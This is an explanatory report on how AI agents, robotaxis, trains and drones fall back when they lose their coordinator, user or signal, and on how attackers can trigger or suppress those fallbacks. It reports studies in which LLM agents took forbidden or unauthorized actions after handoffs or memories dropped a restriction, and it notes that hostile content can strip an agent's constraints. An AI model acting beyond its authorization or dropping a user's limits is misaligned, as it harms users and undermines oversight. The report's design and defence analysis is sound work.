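| 12 s | B sells four units and writes 6 with token 34 | 6 |
| 15 s | A resumes and tries to write 8 with token 33 | 6 |

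At 15 seconds, both agents act as if they were in charge. The database has already accepted token 34, so it rejects A's change. Without the token, the database would show eight units when the shop has only four left. A must now get a new lease, read the current stock of six and write four. Checking the lease again before writing wouldn't have prevented the conflict, because A could freeze between the check and the write.

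The database should check tokens on reads as well. If it checked only writes and A woke at 11.5 seconds, it would accept A's 8, and B would then overwrite it with 6. Kleppmann recommends using tokens for every access. Under that rule, B's read at 11 seconds would have blocked A's write. Raft's term numbers work similarly. Servers reject requests with an old number, and a returning leader steps down when it receives a higher one.

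### What carries over to language-model agents

*HearthNet* (2026) applies several of these methods to language-model agents that run a smart home. If a manager agent misses two heartbeats in a row, a root agent marks it unresponsive and uses a log to sort the manager's tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. The root agent closes the confirmed tasks. It reissues a task in progress only if another manager has the right capability and can get a new lease under the current rules. Otherwise it tries again later or refers the task to a human operator. If the old manager comes back and sends a command based on an expired lease or outdated information, the root agent rejects it.

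The root agent decides from recorded permissions and doesn't try to reconstruct the missing manager's conversation. This works well for turning on a heater, but a user's intentions are often much harder to recover. Suppose a user tells a coordinator to book a hotel for under £150 a night, and mentions that the trip may be cancelled. The coordinator writes "hotel, under £150" in its log and crashes. Raft would copy that entry to every server, but the next coordinator could still book a non-refundable room because the entry leaves out the possible cancellation.

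Winning an election doesn't give an agent the user's permission to act. In Raft, a protocol for keeping servers in agreement, all the servers run the same commands, so any of them can lead. But language-model agents in one system may have different tools and permissions, and their votes can't show that the user would let the winner spend money.

Heartbeats can also miss a failure of coordination. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts 22.0% of reported issues under orchestration and execution. In that paper, one user describes a chain of agents that stopped after the first, and another describes a manager agent that didn't seem to pass work on. Software with either problem could keep sending heartbeats. *OrchestraBench* (2026) points out that a task sent to the wrong agent still produces a plausible answer. *MeshHeal* (2026) therefore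 looks for failing agents by having other agents review their output.

### How often handoffs fail

In the best-known study of failures in multi-agent systems, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven systems into 14 types. Lost conversation history made up 2.8% of failures, unexpected conversation restarts 2.2%, ignored input from another agent 1.9%, and withheld information 0.85%. Together, these four types of lost context and poor handoffs made up just under 8% of failures, or about 15% if failures to ask for clarification (6.8%) are included.

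Most of the runs used older models such as GPT-4o, and the tasks came from benchmarks that mainly score the final answer. As with compaction, those scores may not show when a limit was lost. Newer experiments that put a rule in every task find far higher rates of loss. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on financial rules in which a single agent lost none of the policy facts, but a coordinator with subagents lost 85%.

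In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,296 cases in which one agent had correctly found a reason to stop. In one example, a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. The handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete later, and the next agent tries to send the document.

| How the handoff treated the restriction | Restriction lost its force | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
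|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Worked it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Deferred responsibility for it | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These agents were told to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-binding, which probably raised the rate of forbidden actions. In another test with damaged handoffs, telling agents to check for authorization cut that rate from 85.2% to 1.6%.

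Forbidden actions also fell, from 85.2% to 0%, when Sun and colleagues repaired the handoffs by restoring four facts: that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. The rate was 7.0% when they left out only the order to stop, and 0% when they left out any one of the other facts. In a separate comparison, restoring only the unmet condition left the rate at 73.4%. An agent handing off work therefore has to state that a missing approval blocks the action, not just mention the approval.

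Chen, Zhu and colleagues had the coordinator copy each requirement from the request word for word and add a condition that a program could check. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the program caught 78.7% of decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model checking the same decisions caught 59.0%. The remaining violations disappeared when the researchers supplied a correct list of requirements, so the problem was how the coordinator read the request, which a better record format can't fix by itself.

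### Memories that gain authority

A new coordinator may also rely on shared memory, the notes that agents save for later tasks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, stored memories kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use (citing Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *When Memory Becomes Authority*).

Zhan and colleagues paired each of seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them based on real memory systems. Each combination processed 350 conversations containing a claim from a source that couldn't authorize its later use. For instance, a third party might say that the user lives in Seattle, and the model might record only "The user lives in Seattle". An agent could then update the user's profile, although the user never confirmed the claim.

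This kind of loss happened at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other avoided it only by storing none of the claims. The average rate was only 17.8% because the models left 74.0% of the claims out of memory. About two in three of the claims they did store lost their limits.

An agent that reads a memory without source information has little chance of noticing that the user never authorized the action. When seven models were given such memories, they took the action in 50.3% of the cases where it was unauthorized and 49.4% of those where the user had authorized it. In a test of a complete system, labeling each memory with what it could authorize cut unauthorized actions from 59 in 350 cases to none. The number of authorized tasks completed hardly changed (140 with labels, 139 without). These experiments didn't involve a change of coordinator, but a successor that wasn't part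 of the original conversation would depend on such labels even more.

### Three rules for a worker without a coordinator

The worker's first option is to finish its current step, if that step is reversible, and then wait. This avoids leaving work half done and causes little delay if the coordinator returns a minute later. But a reversible step may still be unauthorized, so the worker needs to stay within the user's limits.

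Letting authority expire requires less judgement. The worker acts only while its lease lasts, and should start a step only if it can finish in time. With 20 seconds left, for example, it shouldn't begin a 30-second step. Expiry stops the worker if the coordinator disappears, but a mistaken coordinator, such as one that has forgotten the user's limits, can keep renewing the lease.

Returning the task to the user is the only rule that can recover an intention nobody wrote down. It is also the slowest rule, and a false alarm interrupts the user unnecessarily. The worker should therefore wait briefly first, as a drone that loses its signal hovers before flying home.

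For all three rules, the handoff record should contain the user's own words, the permitted actions, and Sun and colleagues' four facts about any restriction. The table lists what else each rule requires.

| Rule | Additional contents of the handoff record |
|---|---|
| Finish the current reversible step | Where the step ends, how to undo it, which approval covers it and how often agents have used that approval |
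| Let authority expire | Expiry time, fencing token, and who may renew the lease |
| Return the task to the user | How to reach the user, which work is finished, in progress or blocked, and what the user has to decide |

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that agents may carry out one approval several times when they retry or resume after a crash, so the count of uses matters. If a coordinator makes an approved £500 payment and crashes before recording it, its successor might pay again. The count therefore has to be kept outside the agents, in a store that reserves the approval before the payment goes out. The paper also recommends checking that a worker has no permissions that the agent delegating the task lacks.

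These rules work well in sequence. A worker can finish a reversible step while its lease lasts, stop when the lease expires, and then return the task to the user. Choosing a new coordinator makes sense if the record contains the user's requirements and the user has agreed in advance that another agent may take over. Running 500 software tests could easily meet both conditions, but planning a family's holiday probably couldn't.

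### Comparing the rules in an experiment

Researchers could give the same tasks to groups of agents that differ only in the rule they follow, and interrupt the coordinator before it sends a brief, halfway through a worker's step, or just after an action but before anyone records it. In a third of runs the coordinator would not return, in a third it would return after a replacement had started, and in the rest it would only be slow. Half the handoff records would include all the user's limits, and half would leave one out.

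The researchers would mainly measure unauthorized actions, repeated actions, completed tasks, lost work and messages to the user. They must count completed tasks because a worker that always stopped would score perfectly on unauthorized actions. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% rate of unauthorized actions from a 10% rate, they would need about 430 independent runs for each rule. They should also include a group that elects a new coordinator. If that group does as well as the others when the records are complete but much worse when they omit a limit, the problem lies in the records, not the election.

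## What happens when a whole fleet stops or asks for help at once?

A single agent that stops and asks for instructions causes little trouble, but many doing so at once can cause much more. This can happen in a common-cause loss, when one event makes many agents lose their references together. For example, a power cut can darken every traffic light in a district, or a network fault can cut hundreds of cars off from their operators.

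Defenders of stopping and asking for help argue that each car still does the safest thing it can with the information it has, and that a company can hire more operators. Critics reply that how safe a stop is depends on the traffic around it. Fifty robotaxis waiting at a junction can keep ambulances out of a neighbourhood, while one delays only a few drivers.

A company learns little about this risk from ordinary days. Suppose a fleet sends an average of 10 requests for help a minute and its operators can answer 40. If the cars need help independently, more than 40 requests will arrive in the same minute less than once in a million years. The company would conclude that it had plenty of staff, but an event that affected all the cars at once could still overwhelm them.

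### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Every car that approaches a traffic signal follows it. Waymo programmed its San Francisco robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes the car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The worker advises the car but doesn't steer it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

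On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the state's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) with the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation behind the power cut and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
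| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars to its depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of stuck robotaxis |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

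Waymo reported in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, there was fewer than one long stop for every four crossings, so the four-way-stop rule worked most of the time. According to Waymo, the requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

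The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. In seven, a stalled Waymo blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. The city thinks these figures are too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency, but admits it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

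The city needed Waymo's first-responder hotline to get stalled cars moved. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

Axios reported that several experts initially suspected the blackout had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from their operators. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the evidence somewhat better, because nearly all the stalled cars later drove on, but an unreliable connection could have produced a similar pattern.

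### Waymo's remedy and its critics

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early on out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began sending cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules.

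Philip Koopman, the engineer quoted earlier on car radars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the case was not unusual, since California often loses power. Waymo had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when the city's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during an earlier emergency without getting an effective response.

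Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, raises a more basic objection in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A Level 4 car on the industry's automation scale is supposed to reach a safe state, called a minimal risk condition, without human help. Smith says a car that just pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person has to be ready to step in. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard that would rule out such a pause.

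Waymo's remedy deals well with the problem it had in December, because cars that ask for help less often are less likely to overload the operators. It would help less after an earthquake, when roads may be blocked or full of people and crossing a junction decisively could be wrong. The city's filing mentions earthquakes, gas leaks and evacuation routes.

### How a queue grows

The following example is hypothetical. Waymo hasn't published how many operators were working or how long each request took.

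Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 40 requests a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 cars after ten minutes. The last car then waits 600 / 40 = 15 minutes. Even if requests then fall to 10 a minute, the operators need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

| Change | Requests a minute | Answers a minute | Cars waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the last car |
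|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Twice as many operators | 100 | 80 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 50 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| One answer serves three cars at the same junction | 33 | 40 | Almost none | Seconds |

Halving the number of requests leaves half as many cars in the road as doubling the staff does, and it doesn't require keeping 20 trained people on standby for a blackout.

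A real fleet has a limited number of cars, and a car that is already waiting can't send a new request, so the queue eventually stops growing. Suppose there are 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help after an average of ten minutes' driving. The queue levels off at about 600 cars, because the 400 still moving send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can answer. On average, each car then drives for ten minutes and waits for 15, so 60% of the fleet is standing still at any moment until the outage ends. San Francisco's jam was much milder, with about two long stops per car over 11 hours.

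During a surge, each extra request also makes every car behind it wait 1.5 seconds longer. If 1,000 requests follow, the added waits total 25 minutes, even though an operator answered the original question in half a minute. Individual cars don't account for this delay when deciding whether to ask.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police in Wuhan started receiving reports at 8:57 pm that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Li and Woo's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries.

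One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when the car stopped. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that the 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer, and after half an hour a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". Videos showed that other drivers had hit some of the stopped robotaxis from behind.

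Lu's car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. This suggests that at least one of the cars could still drive and was waiting for an instruction.

Police gave "system failure" as the official, preliminary explanation. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go still had not disclosed the specific cause, and mentioned no published findings from the city.

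Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, states as fact that the cars lost their connection and that this triggered a programmed stop, but it gives no source. The recorded message and a customer service agent's mention of a network fault both support the theory, but neither is a technical finding.

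If the theory is right, the cars in Wuhan had nobody to ask for help, while those in San Francisco could ask but had to wait. Hiring more operators would therefore have helped only in San Francisco.

### How regulators responded

China responded by no longer issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Gioino (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to new cities.

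The halt lasted about three months. Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) reports that Momenta announced a new licence to test robotaxis in Shenzhen on 21 July 2026. Two days later, San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that authorizations were available again. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. FintecDaily describes this as a limited restart that avoided the busy centre, and in one district users could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

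A proposed mandatory national standard may matter more in the long run. According to 凤凰网, the draft completed in June requires a car to cope using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

California's regulator first asked Waymo for figures on its stalled robotaxis. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to give them in January 2026, citing trade secrets. The company published the main figures three weeks later. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on the time and place of each stop.

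At the March hearing, the head of the city's emergency department complained that police and firefighters had become "a default roadside assistance" for stalled robotaxis. Waymo agreed that its cars relied on them too much. That summer the mayor asked the state for tighter rules, and a city supervisor requested an explanation of another traffic breakdown on 4 July, according to KQED.

### The opposite mistake

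A car that is slow to stop or quick to move off causes fewer jams, but it may fail to yield when it should. Waymo filed two recalls over mistakes of this kind on 19 November 2026. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

One recall concerned Waymo cars entering closed motorway lanes, which happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November. The company then updated the software to reduce the problem, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 9 November three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Nobody was hurt. Another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on a motorway.

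California banned Waymo from the state's motorways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then withdrew from motorways nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

The other recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. This was strictly a reference loss, because the officer was still there but the signals no longer reached the car. Rivers says the fault was that the car failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had completed a software update for it on 6 November.

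The evidence doesn't support blaming these mistakes on the decision to make cars more decisive after the blackout. That change concerned dark signals, whereas the motorway incidents involved cones and police. Waymo's cars were also already moving off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted ten days before the blackout, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing. A July 2026 recall report attributes cars entering construction zones to a failure to recognize the zone or to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

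The recalls show that a designer can't solve the problem by having cars take more risks everywhere. Nobody has forbidden a car to cross at a dark signal, so under the expected-cost rule, a wait 30 times as long justifies accepting up to 30 times the risk of going ahead. But when a lane is closed, someone has already decided that cars must stay out, and a long queue for advice doesn't change that decision.

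### Designs for a common-cause loss

The most direct solution is to let each car clear the road by itself. For instance, a car that has waited a minute for an answer could cross the junction slowly, or turn into a side street and park. In the hypothetical surge, no more than about 100 cars would then be waiting at once, however long the surge lasted. This is also the only one of these designs that works without a connection, so it is the most relevant to Wuhan if the press theory is correct. Zhu thought the cars should have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic.

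The car may misjudge what is around it, as the Cruise robotaxi did when it dragged a pedestrian, so the permission should be narrow. It could cover only short, slow movements out of the way of traffic, and exclude any road that cones, barriers or officers have closed.

Staggering the requests doesn't reduce the total time operators need to answer them. At 40 requests a minute, 1,000 requests take 25 minutes in any order. Staggering helps only if cars wait somewhere harmless. Waymo did something similar on the evening of the blackout, when it told cars to park and then brought them back to its depots in waves. A car could also request help before it reaches the junction. At 10 m/s, a request sent from 300 metres away gives an operator 30 seconds to reply, but the car would have to detect from that distance that the signal was dark.

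Operators could instead answer the most urgent requests first. Suppose one request in ten comes from a car that is blocking a junction. These requests take up only 10 of the 40 answers a minute, so the blocking cars hardly wait at all. The last of the other cars waits 20 minutes instead of 15, but those cars are parked, so the longer wait does little harm.

The order also matters because robotaxis block each other. Smith noticed this in images of the San Francisco jam and suggested that operators may have to free particular cars first. A car stuck behind another robotaxi still can't move after an operator answers it. A system that treats each car as a separate case can't take this into account.

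A fleet-wide notice replaces hundreds of separate questions with one decision. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, after which its cars should need less confirmation at dark signals there. But a mistake in the notice can create a common-cause failure, in which every car is misled at once. A notice that is correct for the region can also be wrong for a particular junction. On the evening of the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treated one of them as a four-way stop would have been disobeying an officer.

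Notices also arrive too late for cars that are already stuck. At 5:32 and 5:37 pm that day, the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area around a burning building. At 5:43 pm a Waymo car was still completely blocking a street there, and ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold about it. So a company would have to send its notice early, and cars would need some way to manage without one. For example, a car that has just crossed three dark traffic signals in a row could reasonably infer a power cut.

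San Francisco needed priority rules and an early notice more than it needed cars that proceed more readily without help, because its operators could apparently still reach the fleet. It also needed separate staff for the emergency hotline, so that a surge of requests from the cars couldn't delay calls from ambulance dispatchers.

### Drills and data that would settle the matter

Crash rates can't show whether a fleet is safe in a blackout. Rivers notes that Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure doesn't count harm without a crash, such as a robotaxi delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes.

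The most useful number we don't have is how often remote operators tell a car not to go. If they almost always approve a crossing at a dark signal, asking them adds delay but very little safety. If they approved 3,000 such crossings in a row, Waymo could be 95% confident that they would reject fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo would still need to review the approved crossings for near misses, since an overloaded operator might approve everything.

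Waymo could publish the time and location of every long stop on 20 December, whether the car was in a live lane, whether it was waiting for an answer, and how long the answer took. The city could compare this with its records of delayed ambulances and buses. If Waymo also published how many dark signals its cars crossed and any collisions or near misses, comparing the next large power cut with this one would show whether the remedy had worked.

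Companies can test their fleets before a disaster. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. A good drill would put several dozen cars on a closed course with the traffic lights out, parked obstacles and a person directing traffic at one junction. It would test each design under three conditions: a normal connection, operators who answer after 15 minutes, and no connection.

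The testers should measure how long an ambulance takes to cross the course and how often a car goes when it should have yielded. They need both figures because a fleet that ignored the officer might still let the ambulance through quickly. They could also test the operators without real cars, by sending them 100 simulated requests a minute and timing how soon they get to the ones from cars blocking a junction.

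## Can an attacker trigger the fallback on purpose?

An attacker who wants to trigger an agent's fallback can cut the agent off from the leader, user or instruction it was following, for instance by jamming a radio link. A power cut or network fault can cause the same loss by accident.

People disagree about whether a predictable fallback makes such attacks worse. Its defenders cite the airliner with a failed radio, which controllers can protect because they know what route the pilot will fly. Critics reply that an attacker can use the same knowledge to predict what cutting the agent off from its leader, user or instruction will achieve.

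Keeping the fallback secret wouldn't help for long if anyone can buy the product. Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) studied how four consumer drones respond to losing satellite positioning in *Tractor Beam*. Three of the drones had manuals that didn't describe the response, so the researchers disrupted the signal and watched the pilot's app. The fourth drone's source code was public. Attackers can use the same methods, so designers should assume attackers know the fallback and make sure they gain little by triggering it.

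### What an attacker gains from each response

If an agent returns to its default goal after losing the leader, user or instruction it was following, an attacker who causes that loss also removes any limits that source had imposed. For example, an email agent that loses an instruction to wait may start deleting emails.

If the agent coasts, it acts on stale information for a while, so an attacker who starts jamming a drone's link just before a turn can make it miss the turn.

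If the agent's fallback is to stop, an attacker who triggers it can choose when and where the agent stops. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) points out that an emergency stop is especially dangerous in some places, such as a motorway exit ramp.

If the agent's fallback is to ask a human, an attacker can use up that person's attention by triggering false requests, which delay real ones and encourage operators to approve without looking. The human may also be unable to help. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. It called remote operators twice, which made the problem worse, and the trip took over ten minutes longer.

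An attacker also chooses when the loss happens, so rare attacks can matter more than all the accidents together. Suppose the default goal is dangerous after one accidental loss in 10,000. If one loss in 1,000 is instead an attack timed for a dangerous moment, about 11 losses in 10,000 are dangerous, 10 of them from attacks.

### Narrowing and widening an agent's authority

A fallback narrows an agent's authority if it lets the agent do only some of what it could do before the loss, and widens that authority if the agent gains a new power because the reference is gone.

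Suppose an accounting agent normally needs a manager's approval for every payment, but its fallback is to pay invoices of up to £5,000 if the manager hasn't replied within an hour. A fraudster who can keep the manager from replying can then get a false invoice paid. If the fallback is instead to prepare the payment and wait, the same attack only delays the firm's real payments.

An agent can also gain authority that no one designed it to have, by losing a limit on what it may do. Chen showed that hostile content can make a language-model agent lose a constraint. The attacker can then get the agent to do whatever the constraint had prevented, unless a gate outside the model blocks it.

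Narrowing what an agent may do when it loses contact is usually the better choice, but the resulting disruption can be serious too, as when a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance in San Francisco. Widening its permissions slightly may therefore be worth the risk. For example, a robotaxi might be allowed to clear a junction if it gets no answer for a minute. A jammer could exploit this by blocking the answer, but would gain very little if the permission covered only one slow movement out of traffic.

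### False stop orders on railways

Railways rely heavily on stopping as a fallback. Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) reports that someone used railway radio frequencies to trigger emergency stops in north-western Poland. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* reports that the attack stopped at least 20 trains and disrupted traffic for hours.

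*Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) explains that the stop command had no encryption or authentication, so a false order would stop a train just as a real one would. A Polish security official linked the attack to Russia while the investigation was still under way. The University of Pittsburgh's *Securing Trains from Cyber Threats* reports that the railway maintained the stops couldn't have harmed anyone.

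A similar false alarm stopped four high-speed trains in Taiwan in April 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a university student that October, accusing the student of getting into the railway's radio system.

Both attackers forged an order to stop, which had the same effect as cutting off a train's real signals. The trains gained no new abilities in either case.

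Authentication would help against forged orders but not against physical damage. In September 2026, suspected sabotage at about 30 places caused signal failures across much of the Netherlands, according to CNA's *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage* (2026).

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023 an activist group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group opposed the companies' plans to expand, which a state regulator was about to vote on.

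The tactic worked. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that turned on its flashing lights and stayed where it was. Such a car normally doesn't move until somebody removes the cone. The group did this dozens of times. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles, who reached their third and last car of the evening 70 minutes after meeting up.

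It is less clear why the cars stopped, because neither company answered KQED's questions about it. The cone may have blocked a sensor, or the software may have treated it as an obstacle touching the car. Only a blocked sensor would strictly be a reference loss.

Waymo called the protest "vandalism" and said it would report people to the police, according to TechSpot. An organizer replied that the group wasn't damaging anyone's property. KQED described the legal position as unclear.

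The fallback limited what the protesters gained, because they could stop a car but couldn't make it go anywhere. Still, placing a cone takes seconds, and someone then has to come to the car and remove it. The regulator nevertheless voted 3–1 in August to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours.

### Drones and aircraft without reliable signals

Anti-drone systems protect a site by jamming the pilot's radio link, which triggers an intruding drone's fallback and makes it hover or land. Noh and colleagues consider this inadequate against a drone carrying explosives, because the drone stays over the place it threatens.

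*Survey on UAV Cellular Communications* (2018) warns that an attacker may disconnect a poorly protected drone from its operator and then take control of it instead of just stopping it. The survey recommends encrypting the connection.

An attacker can jam satellite positioning, which drowns out the real signal, or spoof it, which supplies a false one. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) cites a news report that jamming made 46 drones fall during a 2018 show in Hong Kong, causing about HK$1 million of damage.

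Spoofing can exploit the way a drone recovers from its fallback. Noh and colleagues found three kinds of recovery in the drones they tested.

| Drone | After losing satellite positioning | When a signal returns |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard and Phantom 4 | Hovers using other sensors | Uses the signal to hold its position |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its programmed route |
| 3DR Solo | Holds its altitude | Waits for a new command from its pilot |

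The first three drones could recover by accepting a false signal. The Solo is safer once in its fallback, because it ignores satellite signals until the pilot intervenes. But it enters the fallback only after about a second of inconsistent readings, and the researchers could deceive a simulated Solo without exceeding that tolerance. So an attacker may want to prevent a fallback instead of triggering it.

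The causes of the most serious recent cases are still in dispute. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that two Ukrainian drones flew into Latvia from Russia on 7 May 2026 and damaged four empty tanks at a fuel depot. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had deliberately diverted them using electronic warfare.

Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that six of the drones fell in Estonia. The country's defence minister, Martin Herem, listed Russian interference and mistakes in setting the routes as possible causes. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on 11 November and set off alerts telling residents to seek shelter. Herem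 had no confirmed explanation for the one that reached Estonia.

A Russian deputy foreign minister says the Baltic states have been enabling the attacks, according to *Baltic States Provide Airspace for Ukrainian Drones Attacking Russian Infrastructure* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonian airspace, and Herem said there was no evidence in the wreckage that it had.

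The design of a fallback depends on the cause. If jamming sent the drones off course, they may have relied on their own motion sensors for too long, and a time limit on doing so would help. If spoofing did it, they may never have detected that they had lost the true signal, so they would have needed an independent check on their position.

Airliners usually have such alternatives. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in Finland. The aircraft climbed away, approached a different runway from another direction and landed on time. The source of the jamming is disputed. For the wave over Stockholm, an analyst suspected a ship with its tracker switched off, while a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia.

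### Defences and their costs

An authenticated heartbeat carries a code that the sender computes with a secret key, and a counter that stops anyone from reusing an old message. With both, an attacker can't pretend that an absent pilot is still there. The same method would let trains reject forged stop orders. But authentication can't stop an attacker from blocking real messages, and managing the keys takes work. If a train has the wrong key, it may ignore a real emergency order, so a railway might reasonably prefer to tolerate some false stops.

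Independent confirmation means checking a second source before switching to the fallback. The Phantom 4 also used GLONASS, Russia's satellite system, and didn't accept the false GPS signal until the researchers interfered with GLONASS too. Two different kinds of sources, such as satellites and a camera, are harder to attack at the same time, but they add cost and weight.

The designer must also decide what to do when the sources disagree. If the agent switches only when both report a loss, an attacker can suppress the fallback by faking one of them. If it switches when either reports a loss, an attacker can trigger the fallback by disrupting one.

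A delay before switching filters out short interruptions. Suppose a drone's control link fails 30 times a day for harmless reasons, and the chance that an outage lasts longer than t seconds is e^(−t/2), which makes the average outage two seconds. With a delay of t seconds, the number of false triggers a day is

30 × e^(−t/2).

| Delay | False triggers | Distance flown at 10 m/s after a real loss |
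|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 18 a day | 10 metres |
| 5 seconds | 2.5 a day | 50 metres |
| 10 seconds | One every 5 days | 100 metres |
| 20 seconds | One every 2 years | 200 metres |

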